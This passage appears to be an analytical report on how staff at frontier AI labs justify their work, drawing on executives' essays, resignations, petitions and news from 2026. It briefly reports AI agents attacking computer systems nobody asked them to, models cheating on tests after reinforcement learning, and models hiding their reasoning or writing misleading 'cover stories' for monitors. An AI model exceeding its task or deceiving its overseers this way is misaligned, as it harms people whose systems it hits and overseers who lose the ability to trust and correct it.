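People at frontier AI labs have even more of what those students wanted. Leading researchers can earn millions of dollars a year. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic created hundreds of millionaires when it first sold shares to the public. Amodei asks recruits who have turned down other companies to tell those companies why, which makes sense only if many recruits have several offers. The work also brings scientific honors. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict the structure of proteins.

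Lab employees don't seem desperate to leave. *#2 AI Labs*, an analysis of 2025 figures, found that 80% of people hired by Anthropic were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Some may have moved for ethical reasons, though Anthropic's shares were also an attraction.

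The labs are bidding against one another for scarce skills, so these salaries are not evidence of a wage premium for immoral work. Accountants' pay would be a better clue, because accountants could do the same job almost anywhere. If a lab paid its accountants no more than other successful technology companies do, stigma would probably not be costing it much.

Pay and prestige may act as a status shield, but they don't always prevent stigma. Newspapers held bankers' pay against them after the 2008 financial crisis, and the same could happen to the new millionaires at AI labs if AI puts many people out of work.

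### A contested stigma

Frontier AI work is stigmatized in some circles, but society as a whole is divided about it. Unlike the stigma on embalming, this stigma is not pervasive, because many people do not know what the labs do and many who do know admire it. In one week, a lab employee might meet a student who envies her, a truck driver who fears for his job and a former housemate who thinks she is helping to end the world.

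People disapprove of AI labs for both present harms and an expected catastrophe, but the two kinds of disapproval seem to have different targets. Complaints about jobs and data centers are common and mostly aimed at companies, executives and the government. Explicit calls to condemn ordinary employees come mainly from people who expect a catastrophe. To someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, nearly the whole job is strongly tainted, and better working methods would not change that. Someone who objects to data centers, however, might be satisfied if the company paid for its own power plants.

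Industries are rarely stigmatized for a catastrophe that critics only predict. When Philip Morris's staff defended cigarettes, smoking had already killed millions of people, so anyone who denied the harm was wrong about the past. An AI researcher can agree with her critics that risking human extinction would be monstrous and still think their forecast is mistaken. If she is right, most of the case for condemning her disappears. A disaster that people blamed on AI could spread the stigma very quickly.

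Some AI researchers evidently share part of the critics' outlook. According to Qureshi, Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Nearly all of them said they had no idea, and that there might not be many jobs left. They were worried about what AI would do, but that does not mean they felt judged for building it. To find out, social scientists could ask lab employees the questions from the Macau study of casino dealers, starting with how morally dirty they think other people consider their work.

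## Which of these justifications appear in frontier AI labs?

Gusterson published an ethnography of Livermore, but no social scientist appears to have published one of a frontier AI lab. The evidence consists of company documents, executives' essays and remarks, and accounts by people who left. Chief executives write for investors and regulators as well as the public, so their essays may not match their private beliefs. People who resign and then write about it are not typical, since most of their colleagues stayed.

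Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, whose chief executive and former employees publish long essays. The evidence on Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is mostly remarks by their leaders, so a tactic that seems typical of Anthropic may be just as common at the other labs.

### Protection against worse builders

Critics say that building advanced AI endangers everybody. The labs usually reply that somebody will build it anyway, so the world is safer if a careful company does. This reframes the work as protection. It is also the stronger form of the replaceability argument, in which refusing to do the work would cause harm rather than just change nothing.

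The argument is older than most of the labs. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." They helped found OpenAI that December. Amodei and several colleagues thought OpenAI took safety too lightly and left to start Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, said in July 2023 that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this seemed unrealistic, so his new company, xAI, would try to build it well. Mark Zuckerberg made a milder claim in July 2025, saying that Meta planned to give everyone a personal superintelligence, while rivals wanted to direct it centrally.

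At most one of these companies can be the most careful. Each new company also gave the others another competitor to worry about, so the argument became truer partly because people acted on it.

Amodei (2026) gives the fullest defense in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see what happens inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. He also argues that because many companies and countries can build powerful AI, a careful company that refused to build it would leave those choices to the others.

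Amodei argues that a careful company can also improve its rivals' choices by publishing safety techniques for them to copy and attracting recruits they would like to hire. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and argues that it could make the overall risk lower than it would be without Anthropic. He says the leading company has the most influence but admits that leading also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

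Some evidence suggests that AI labs copy their rivals' safety policies. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied safeguards to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. But the British government was asking AI companies for safety policies at the time, so Anthropic's example may not be the only reason they did.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the effect exists but doubts that its benefits outweigh the harm. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic pulls its rivals toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's own practices far from adequate. He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks an example set from there is less powerful.

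In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, write that AI should empower people and leave them in control. They treat this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities. They also argue that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. By that reasoning, an additional competitor can be a safeguard, whereas Amodei sees careless competitors as a danger.

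TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* had reported in August that Altman was similarly worried about a few powerful companies dominating AI. He runs one of them, but he could still be right. If he is, people outside OpenAI should have real power over what the company does.

Both men also want to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted outside evaluators inside every lab, then limits agreed among democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that in November Anthropic postponed the first stage of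 training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

Altman and Brockman go further in one respect, writing that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Without those details, an employee cannot tell whether her lab has kept the promise.

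### The argument from China

Amodei's September essay also contains a version of the argument about countries. He writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." This resembles the Livermore designers' belief that Western countries could be trusted with the bomb.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

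Someone can fear a Chinese lead without supporting a race now. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if China seems determined to race regardless, and then go as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If Lifland is right, Amodei's plan cannot deliver the safety he promises unless China slows down too.

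The claim about China therefore depends on how Chinese leaders would respond if the United States offered a deal that both sides could verify. Lab employees have no special knowledge of this. The Chinese response to a serious American offer would be much better evidence than further written arguments.

### Cures and prosperity

The other main reframing presents AI as the route to a better life. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in an April 2025 television interview that AI might help end disease within about a decade. Amodei made a similar forecast in September 2026, and said one reason for his urgency was that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. OpenAI's November essay also mentions treatments for diseases, along with scientific discovery and new businesses.

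Tobacco executives could not offer comparable benefits. If the forecasts are right, AI could save many people who would die during a delay. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 30 million deaths. But human extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so on these assumptions a year's delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay.

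Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By his estimate, then, the hope of cures is a good reason to build AI eventually but a poor reason to hurry. Finding cures also may not require superintelligence. Google DeepMind predicted the structures of proteins with a specialized system that nobody expects to pose a takeover risk. If such systems could find most of the cures nearly as soon, the hope of cures would justify building them but do little to justify other AI development.

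### Safer than whom?

A lab that calls itself careful is usually comparing itself with other labs. This is recalibrating, because critics compare the lab with a world in which it does not build the technology. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who writes as So8res, describes the excuse as a belief that the labs cannot stop the race but can take part more safely than their competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) is unsure whether that could ever make the work moral, but he is confident that anyone who accepts such a responsibility must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race.

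A lab can be much safer than its rivals and still make the world more dangerous. Suppose that without the lab, its rivals would build superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The lab has a 40% chance of building it first, in which case the chance of catastrophe would be 10%. The table uses these invented numbers to show how the total chance of catastrophe depends on the lab's effect on its rivals.

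| Effect on the rivals | Risk if a rival is first | Overall risk with the lab | Overall risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They copy its safety practices | 15% | 13% | 20% |
| They carry on as before | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| They hurry to keep up | 30% | 22% | 20% |

In the last row, the lab is three times as safe as its rivals, but its existence has raised the overall risk. An employee who knows only that her lab has the best safety record cannot tell which row describes her lab.

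### The interest of the work

Some people at the labs refocus on the work itself. When xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that even if it weren't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Curiosity can be a sincere motive, but it is no answer to people who object that AI could kill them.

Love of the technology seems to have been slightly awkward to admit at early Anthropic, where, unlike at Livermore, the expected reason for taking the job was a moral one. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes a lunch at which a colleague says they are all there because they worry about "x-risk", meaning risks to humanity's survival. A teammate answers that some of them just think the technology is cool and want to build things with it. After a pause, somebody changes the subject.

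Lab employees can also refocus on safety. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks and informing the public about them. The claim would be easier to judge with figures for the share of staff and computing power involved. Even a large share would not show that the rest of the work is safe, just as having a responsible-gambling department does not show that a casino's slot machines are harmless. A better measure is how often safety researchers' findings have delayed a model or changed it at some cost to the company.

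### A junior employee's year

Vendrov worked at Anthropic from October 2022 to May 2023, when it began to grow from about forty people. He warns that he is describing one man's experience in a junior role, not what Anthropic is like. He wrote down very little at the time, has changed some personal details and gives only the gist of conversations. Emotional moments are overrepresented because he remembers them best and can describe them without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements.

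His colleagues tried not to look greedy. Before he joined, a recruiter asked whether he would pledge to donate two-thirds of his shares, as all the co-founders had. He said yes, though he was not sure whether the job depended on it. One evening a chef served all-you-can-eat sushi at the office, and the next day a co-founder wrote that this had made him uncomfortable and he would prefer rice and beans. Such gestures are a defense against the accusation people made against bankers, that they did it for the money, but not against the accusation that the work is dangerous. A person who is giving away most of her fortune may find the second accusation harder to take seriously.

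By November, Vendrov had doubts. He had hoped to help decide how Anthropic could use its models for good, but found that the company had mostly decided already and was pursuing business such as automated customer support to pay for larger models and more research. He also did not see how its approach to alignment would work for much more powerful systems. He put these doubts aside because his colleagues were brilliant and the leaders responded well to criticism.

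In December, a friend at the opera told him he was obviously unhappy. He agreed, but he could not win any of the debates at work and concluded that he needed better arguments. When he complained to his manager that he had no time for projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours to make time for them.

This is an unusual social buffer. Slaughterhouse recruits and hospital guards learn not to show discomfort, while Vendrov could object as much as he liked but lost the arguments. From inside the company, he had no good way to tell whether his colleagues won because they were right or because many clever people had spent a long time preparing answers to objections like his.

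Security made the outside world seem more distant. An FBI agent told the staff that foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting them. One sleepless night, Vendrov phoned two outsiders about his fear that Anthropic was creating a billion "traumatized bureaucrats", meaning timid, obedient AI assistants that suited corporations and governments. Afterwards he wondered whether to report the second conversation to the security team, although he could not remember sharing any secrets.

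The company's precautions were probably sensible, because its models were worth stealing. They also meant that an employee with a troubled conscience had to be careful about whom he talked to.

### Discounting critics

Lab leaders use social weighting on outside critics too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. He said they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. But he praised people who had thought soberly about AI's risks for years.

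Eight months later, Amodei himself proposed slowing AI down. He said the idea had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to write laws and negotiate with one another, which Amodei now says the world urgently needs to do. Some of the people he called least sensible may have been right about a slowdown before he was, for reasons he still does not accept.

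In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticizes Amodei's new position. He welcomes the argument that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public when Amodei made the argument. He also objects to letting the industry police itself, however sincere Amodei may be.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

The most detailed account of how a lab's distrust of its rivals helps justify its own work comes from Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee. He joined in October 2024, did research on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. He quit in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He then had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media.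 *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published that November, explains how these conversations changed his mind.

Zarkesh was attracted by the sincere belief of Anthropic's founders that the people developing AI should understand its risks and be willing to make sacrifices to avoid them. He thinks that the company selects altruistic staff and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But people who believe their company will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to give up a safety principle that might let a rival overtake it.

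He says this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first, the company was unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh says competitive pressure also weakened its safety policies. He gives two examples: the company removed a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to stop offering "zero data retention", under which it does not keep business customers' data.

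Zarkesh joined Anthropic more than three years after it started, so he cannot have seen the first of these changes firsthand. A company could also make such changes for good reasons, if its rivals turned out to be faster or more reckless than it had expected. But each change better accommodated the work Anthropic was already doing, which is how ethical fading would look from outside.

His main argument is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors, and especially of Altman, whatever they do. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead, and the better it thinks of OpenAI, the weaker that justification becomes.

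Zarkesh thinks the same incentive affects individuals, because people whose identity rests on altruism find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. As he saw competitors come to share Anthropic's worries, he found that possibility harder to dismiss, and it unsettled him that work he was proud of might have made the world worse. He had begun to question the company while he worked there, but he did not see the full extent of his "motivated reasoning" until he left, because he was surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people who shared his biases. He described the culture as a "hive mind" even while he was an employee, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026).

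Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese companies, which can train their own models on the answers Anthropic's models give. He also thinks its hostility toward competitors and China has made cooperation harder. As an example, he cites Amodei's second essay, which he thought dismissed an important safety disclosure by OpenAI in a single sentence. OpenAI had published figures on how well its models predict text, which labs normally guard closely, to help the industry agree on a common measure of progress. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, though he accepts that OpenAI may favor a measure that suits its own competitive position.

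He also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for setting precedents for safety and openness, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and making the public more aware of the risks. He counts three recent decisions as real sacrifices: bringing in outside evaluators, delaying the next large training run, and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. He urges his former colleagues to talk to people outside, and hopes that Amodei and Altman will talk to each other more.

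Distrust can be justified even when people have an incentive to feel it. Zarkesh acknowledges that there are historical reasons for Anthropic's distrust. He may also have swapped one group's influence for another's, since people at rival labs had every reason to make a good impression on him. Researchers could test this distrust by showing Anthropic staff a set of safety decisions, such as a six-week training delay, and randomly attributing each to Anthropic or OpenAI. If staff called the same delay responsible when it was attributed to Anthropic but a publicity stunt when it was attributed to OpenAI, the company's name would explain the difference. OpenAI's staff should take the same test.

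Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September, also thought Anthropic was trapped by its own reasoning. According to Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, he believed that many people at OpenAI had not yet grasped the danger, while people at Anthropic had grasped it and concluded that they must build the technology before somebody else did.

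### When is the replaceability argument right?

When the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he had not done the work, somebody else would have. That claim may still be true, depending on who refuses the work and what happens after they refuse.

For a single employee, the argument is correct if the lab would quickly fill her job with someone equally good. Labs get many applications, but the person who gets the offer is probably better at the job than the runner-up, at least in the lab's opinion. A company that pays a researcher millions of dollars a year evidently doesn't think the next applicant would do as well. Researchers could compare teams that unexpectedly lost a member, perhaps to illness or a visa problem, with similar teams that did not. If both kept the same pace, the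 argument would be sound for jobs like hers. The stronger claim that refusing makes things worse would also require the replacement to be more careless than she is.

The effect of a whole lab's withdrawal depends on how much later the same capabilities would arrive without it. Even if rivals usually match a new model within two months, the delay could be longer than that, because rivals may be moving so fast only to keep up with the leader. Their internal plans would show whether they raised spending or cut testing after a competitor's release. Such records might become public in a lawsuit, as the tobacco companies' did.

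The recent pauses offer a more immediate test of the claim that somebody else will always press ahead. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic has put off its next training run until January. The claim would look much weaker if rivals slowed down as well, but if they used the time to overtake the two labs, the labs were right that a company cannot safely slow down alone. Altman had told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

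The replaceability argument can also hold for each employee individually but fail for employees as a group. A lab can replace one engineer who leaves on principle, but it could hardly replace half its engineers if they left together, and each of them might be staying because the others are.

### Should safety researchers join?

People who fear advanced AI disagree about whether to work on safety at the companies building it. Supporters say that researchers inside a lab can study the strongest models and use far more computing power. Lab researchers can also directly persuade the people who will train the next system, while outsiders have to rely on those people reading their papers.

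AI lab workers also have a version of the replaceability argument. If a worried researcher turns the job down, someone less worried will probably take it. If she then looks for money to do independent work, she may get a grant that would otherwise have gone to another worried researcher. The lab would then have a less careful employee, and there would be no more researchers working outside the labs than before.

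If another applicant would have done the harmful part of her job, another applicant might have done the useful part too, and labs have many more applicants for safety teams than places. She needs a reason to count herself as replaceable for the harm but not for the good, such as a rare skill or an unusual willingness to tell managers what they don't want to hear.

Opponents say that safety work excuses continued scaling and often helps the company go faster. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them better behaved but also turned them into products that millions of people wanted to buy. A researcher who plans to blow the whistle may get only one chance, and may never be senior enough to see what matters.

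Opponents also worry that the job will change her. Most people expect to influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, and they cannot all be right. High pay and shares that vest only if she stays make leaving harder. People on both sides have suggested that she write down in advance what would make her resign, live on much less than her salary, and keep friends who don't work at a lab. Vendrov's friend at the opera noticed his unhappiness before he had admitted it at work.

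The answer probably differs from job to job. A safety researcher has a strong case if she can name a dangerous flaw her team found, a decision that changed as a result, and a reason to think nobody else would have found the flaw in time. If her team's findings have only made launches go more smoothly, the opponents are probably right about her job.

### The justifications side by side

The table compares the labs' justifications with the closest ones from older industries. A lab's justification can closely resemble an older one and still be true, so the last column gives a fact that would help decide whether it is.

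| Tactic | Lab example | Closest older example | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reframing: protection | Amodei, November 2026: a careful lab lowers the overall risk | Livermore designers said that their weapons prevented war | Whether the lab improves its rivals' safety by more than it speeds them up |
| Reframing: benefits | Hassabis, April 2025: AI may help to end disease | Philip Morris International says that its new devices help smokers give up cigarettes | Whether slower or more specialized AI would bring the same cures nearly as soon |
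| Reframing: denying responsibility | Hinton, May 2023: somebody else would have done it | A Los Alamos engineer said that the Russians and Chinese were going "full tilt" | How much later the work would happen if the person or lab stopped |
| Recalibrating | The excuse So8res described in November 2026: we race more safely than the others | Arms makers say that guided weapons kill fewer bystanders than older ones | The total risk with the lab, compared with the total risk without it |
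| Refocusing: craft | Musk, July 2025: he would like to be alive to see it | Slot-machine designers thought about beating their competitors | None, because the remark makes no claim about harm |
| Refocusing: safety work | Amodei, September 2026: a substantial fraction of Anthropic's efforts goes to risks | Casinos advertise their responsible-gambling programs | How often safety findings have delayed or changed a model at a cost to the lab |
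| Social weighting: critics | Amodei, January 2026: the "least sensible voices" rose to the top | Philip Morris executives admitted to a "bunker mentality" | Whether the critics' forecasts have been less accurate than the lab's |
| Social weighting: rivals | Zarkesh, November 2026: Anthropic has an incentive to distrust OpenAI | Livermore scientists trusted Western countries with the bomb and distrusted others | Whether rivals keep costly safety promises when nobody forces them to |
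| Social buffer | Vendrov, 2022–23: long hours, a shared mission and arguments he could not win | Livermore's secrecy bound its scientists to one another | Whether people change their minds after leaving without learning any new facts about the risk |

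## Where does AI lab culture depart from the pattern?

Ashforth and Kreiner expected people in morally tainted work to draw together, condemn their critics, and play down the harm they do. Philip Morris mostly fits this pattern, though in internal memos its leaders discussed getting out of the cigarette business. By contrast, many people at frontier AI labs said publicly in 2026 that their own work might kill everyone.

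Some of this began in February, when an Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry and an OpenAI employee wrote that he finally felt the "existential threat" of AI, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans, fearing that ChatGPT could manipulate users who had confided in it about their health and relationships (CNN, 2026). OpenAI could have met her objection by changing how it made money, but the objections in September were to the labs' main business.

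### Two departures from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training AI models on vast amounts of text (pretraining), resigned from Anthropic in early September. He wrote in his resignation post that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post in full.

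He thought the two companies had different problems. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," which sounds like ethical fading. He described people at Anthropic as seeing the danger and treating it as their reason to build, which sounds like reframing. If he is right, seeing the harm clearly is not enough to make people stop. He had worked at both companies, but one researcher's impression of what "many" colleagues think is only rough evidence.

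Several of Coxon's colleagues backed him while still working at the company he had denounced, whereas the model would predict that they would call him naive or disloyal. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

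Hubinger's estimate is within the normal range for the field. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of AI. Lab staff who give estimates like his evidently don't play down the danger compared with other researchers.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post became news. In Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he says many of his former colleagues are "terrified" by the systems they are building. They feel they must either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. This is the replaceability argument, but Benton's colleagues seem to find it painful rather than comforting.

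Benton responded by joining METR, an independent organization that assesses the risks of AI systems. He thinks politicians will not restrain AI companies while nobody outside can see what those companies are doing, so he wants the companies to report safety incidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their models are improving, and let outsiders check their safety measures against minimum standards.

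### A petition that the bosses signed

By July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control. The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and Nolan later put the number at more than 1,300.

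The petition asks for less than its reputation suggests. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It neither asks any company to stop training a model nor specifies how fast AI should advance.

The signatories also include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so an engineer at Anthropic risked little by signing. The petition is good evidence that worry is respectable at every level of these companies, but it only weakly suggests that employees are willing to defy their managers.

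### Researchers who can change company policy

Some researchers have more influence than they would get from signing a petition. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from October, describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives and affect what companies tell the government. The most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that to keep such people, chief executives had to put safety first and accept regulation.

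Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent audit bill in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

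OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that the company debated a lot internally, but that its policy positions ultimately depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. A less flattering explanation, according to people close to the companies, is that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to influence the rules. Employees who pushed for a bill may therefore take credit for a decision their managers would have made anyway.

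AI lab staff may not keep their influence. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that a researcher who had recently left a top AI company told CNN that models might soon do the work of many staff, which would weaken the staff's bargaining power. "Somebody else will do it" would then be true even if every human applicant refused, because a model could do the work.

### Fears about unreleased models

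By November, the argument had shifted to unreleased models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

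The sources had specific reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can also teach it to cheat on them. Researchers have tried to catch cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Marks had written that employees' concern rose with seniority. Both accounts could be right if senior people are very worried but press ahead anyway.

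OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might hold back even if that hurt its own interests. The spokesperson pointed out that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security.

Mills's sources were anonymous, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than content ones, so the report doesn't establish what share of employees agree with them. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, covered the same story for Gizmodo under the subheading "Are we the baddies?", which is Gizmodo's joke, not a quote from an employee.

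### The mental toll

Some people who work on AI risk have become ill or exhausted. Several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute had taken leave or received counseling for psychological difficulties, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026). Four people familiar with the matter mentioned the intense testing before each new model's release and the technology's unexpectedly fast progress.

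The institute is a government body that tests the labs' models, so its staff have no product to defend. Their distress may also come partly from long hours, which exhaust people in many other research jobs. Evidence from inside the companies is limited, but one employee of a top AI company told CNN that fear of what AI could do to humanity kept them up at night.

Distress is harder to fake than a worried post, and few people would take medical leave just to appear concerned. But distress doesn't show that someone will act. The Florida prison counselor whom Press describes was in great distress and still said nothing.

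### Clear sight or a mark of good character?

Lab staff may be this candid because they see the danger clearly and can talk about it with little risk to their careers. A machine operator at a cigarette factory would probably have been fired for telling a newspaper that the product killed people, but a researcher whom three companies want to hire can make more alarming claims about her employer's product and keep her job.

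But open worry may also have become a mark of good character that lets the work continue. Among people who fear extinction, a researcher who admits she is frightened seems serious and unselfish. She then trains the next model, feeling that it is safer in her hands than in those of someone who isn't afraid. This is a form of reframing, because her worry becomes a reason for her to do the work instead of a reason to stop. Zarkesh's letter describes how altruism can have a similar effect.

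Her fear could be sincere either way. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were not saying such things as marketing. There is no reason to think he was lying, but nobody can offer him that trade. Anthropic could offer its staff a similar one by holding a secret ballot on a six-month delay, after telling them how much the delay would probably reduce the value of their shares.

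Marks's remark about seniority is similarly ambiguous. Senior staff may worry more because they know more, or worried people may be more likely to get promoted at Anthropic, as DeWitt thought hawkish people were at Livermore.

### What has the worry cost anyone?

Acts that require sacrifice are better evidence of conscientiousness than statements are, because someone who only wants to appear conscientious will usually choose something easier. The table lists the main examples from 2026.

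| Act | What it cost | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models | Time against its competitors | It came after its agents had attacked outside computer systems |
| Anthropic's delay of its next training run | At least six weeks | Better security also protects the company |
| Coxon's and Benton's resignations | Their jobs and any shares that had not vested | Most of the people who share their fears have stayed |
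| OpenAI's support for the Illinois and California bills | Some freedom from regulation | It may have expected regulation anyway |
| Brockman's canceled donation | Political influence | It saved him $25 million |

The resignations and training delays are hard to explain if worry is only for show. But the labs have also acted less cautiously. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best released model. *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Wright argues that the profit motive has so far prevented any large-scale slowdown.

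The removed pledge is a good reason to give more weight to support for binding rules than to promises. After Anthropic went public in November, Amodei wrote that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. A future board could abandon that promise but would still have to obey a law. A company that supports a strict law before anyone expects it to pass gives up more than one that endorses a popular bill at the last moment.

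The sacrifices made so far suggest that some people at the labs mean what they say, and that their fear has changed some decisions. These sacrifices do not show that most worried employees would accept a serious loss to reduce the risk. A better test would track employees who publicly express fear and compare them with colleagues who have similar jobs and shareholdings. If the worried employees were no more likely to resign, refuse an assignment or delay a launch, their worry would look mostly like a way of coping with the work. If a large group of them refused to start a training run that they considered unsafe, that would be much stronger evidence of their sincerity than signatures on public statements.

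### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

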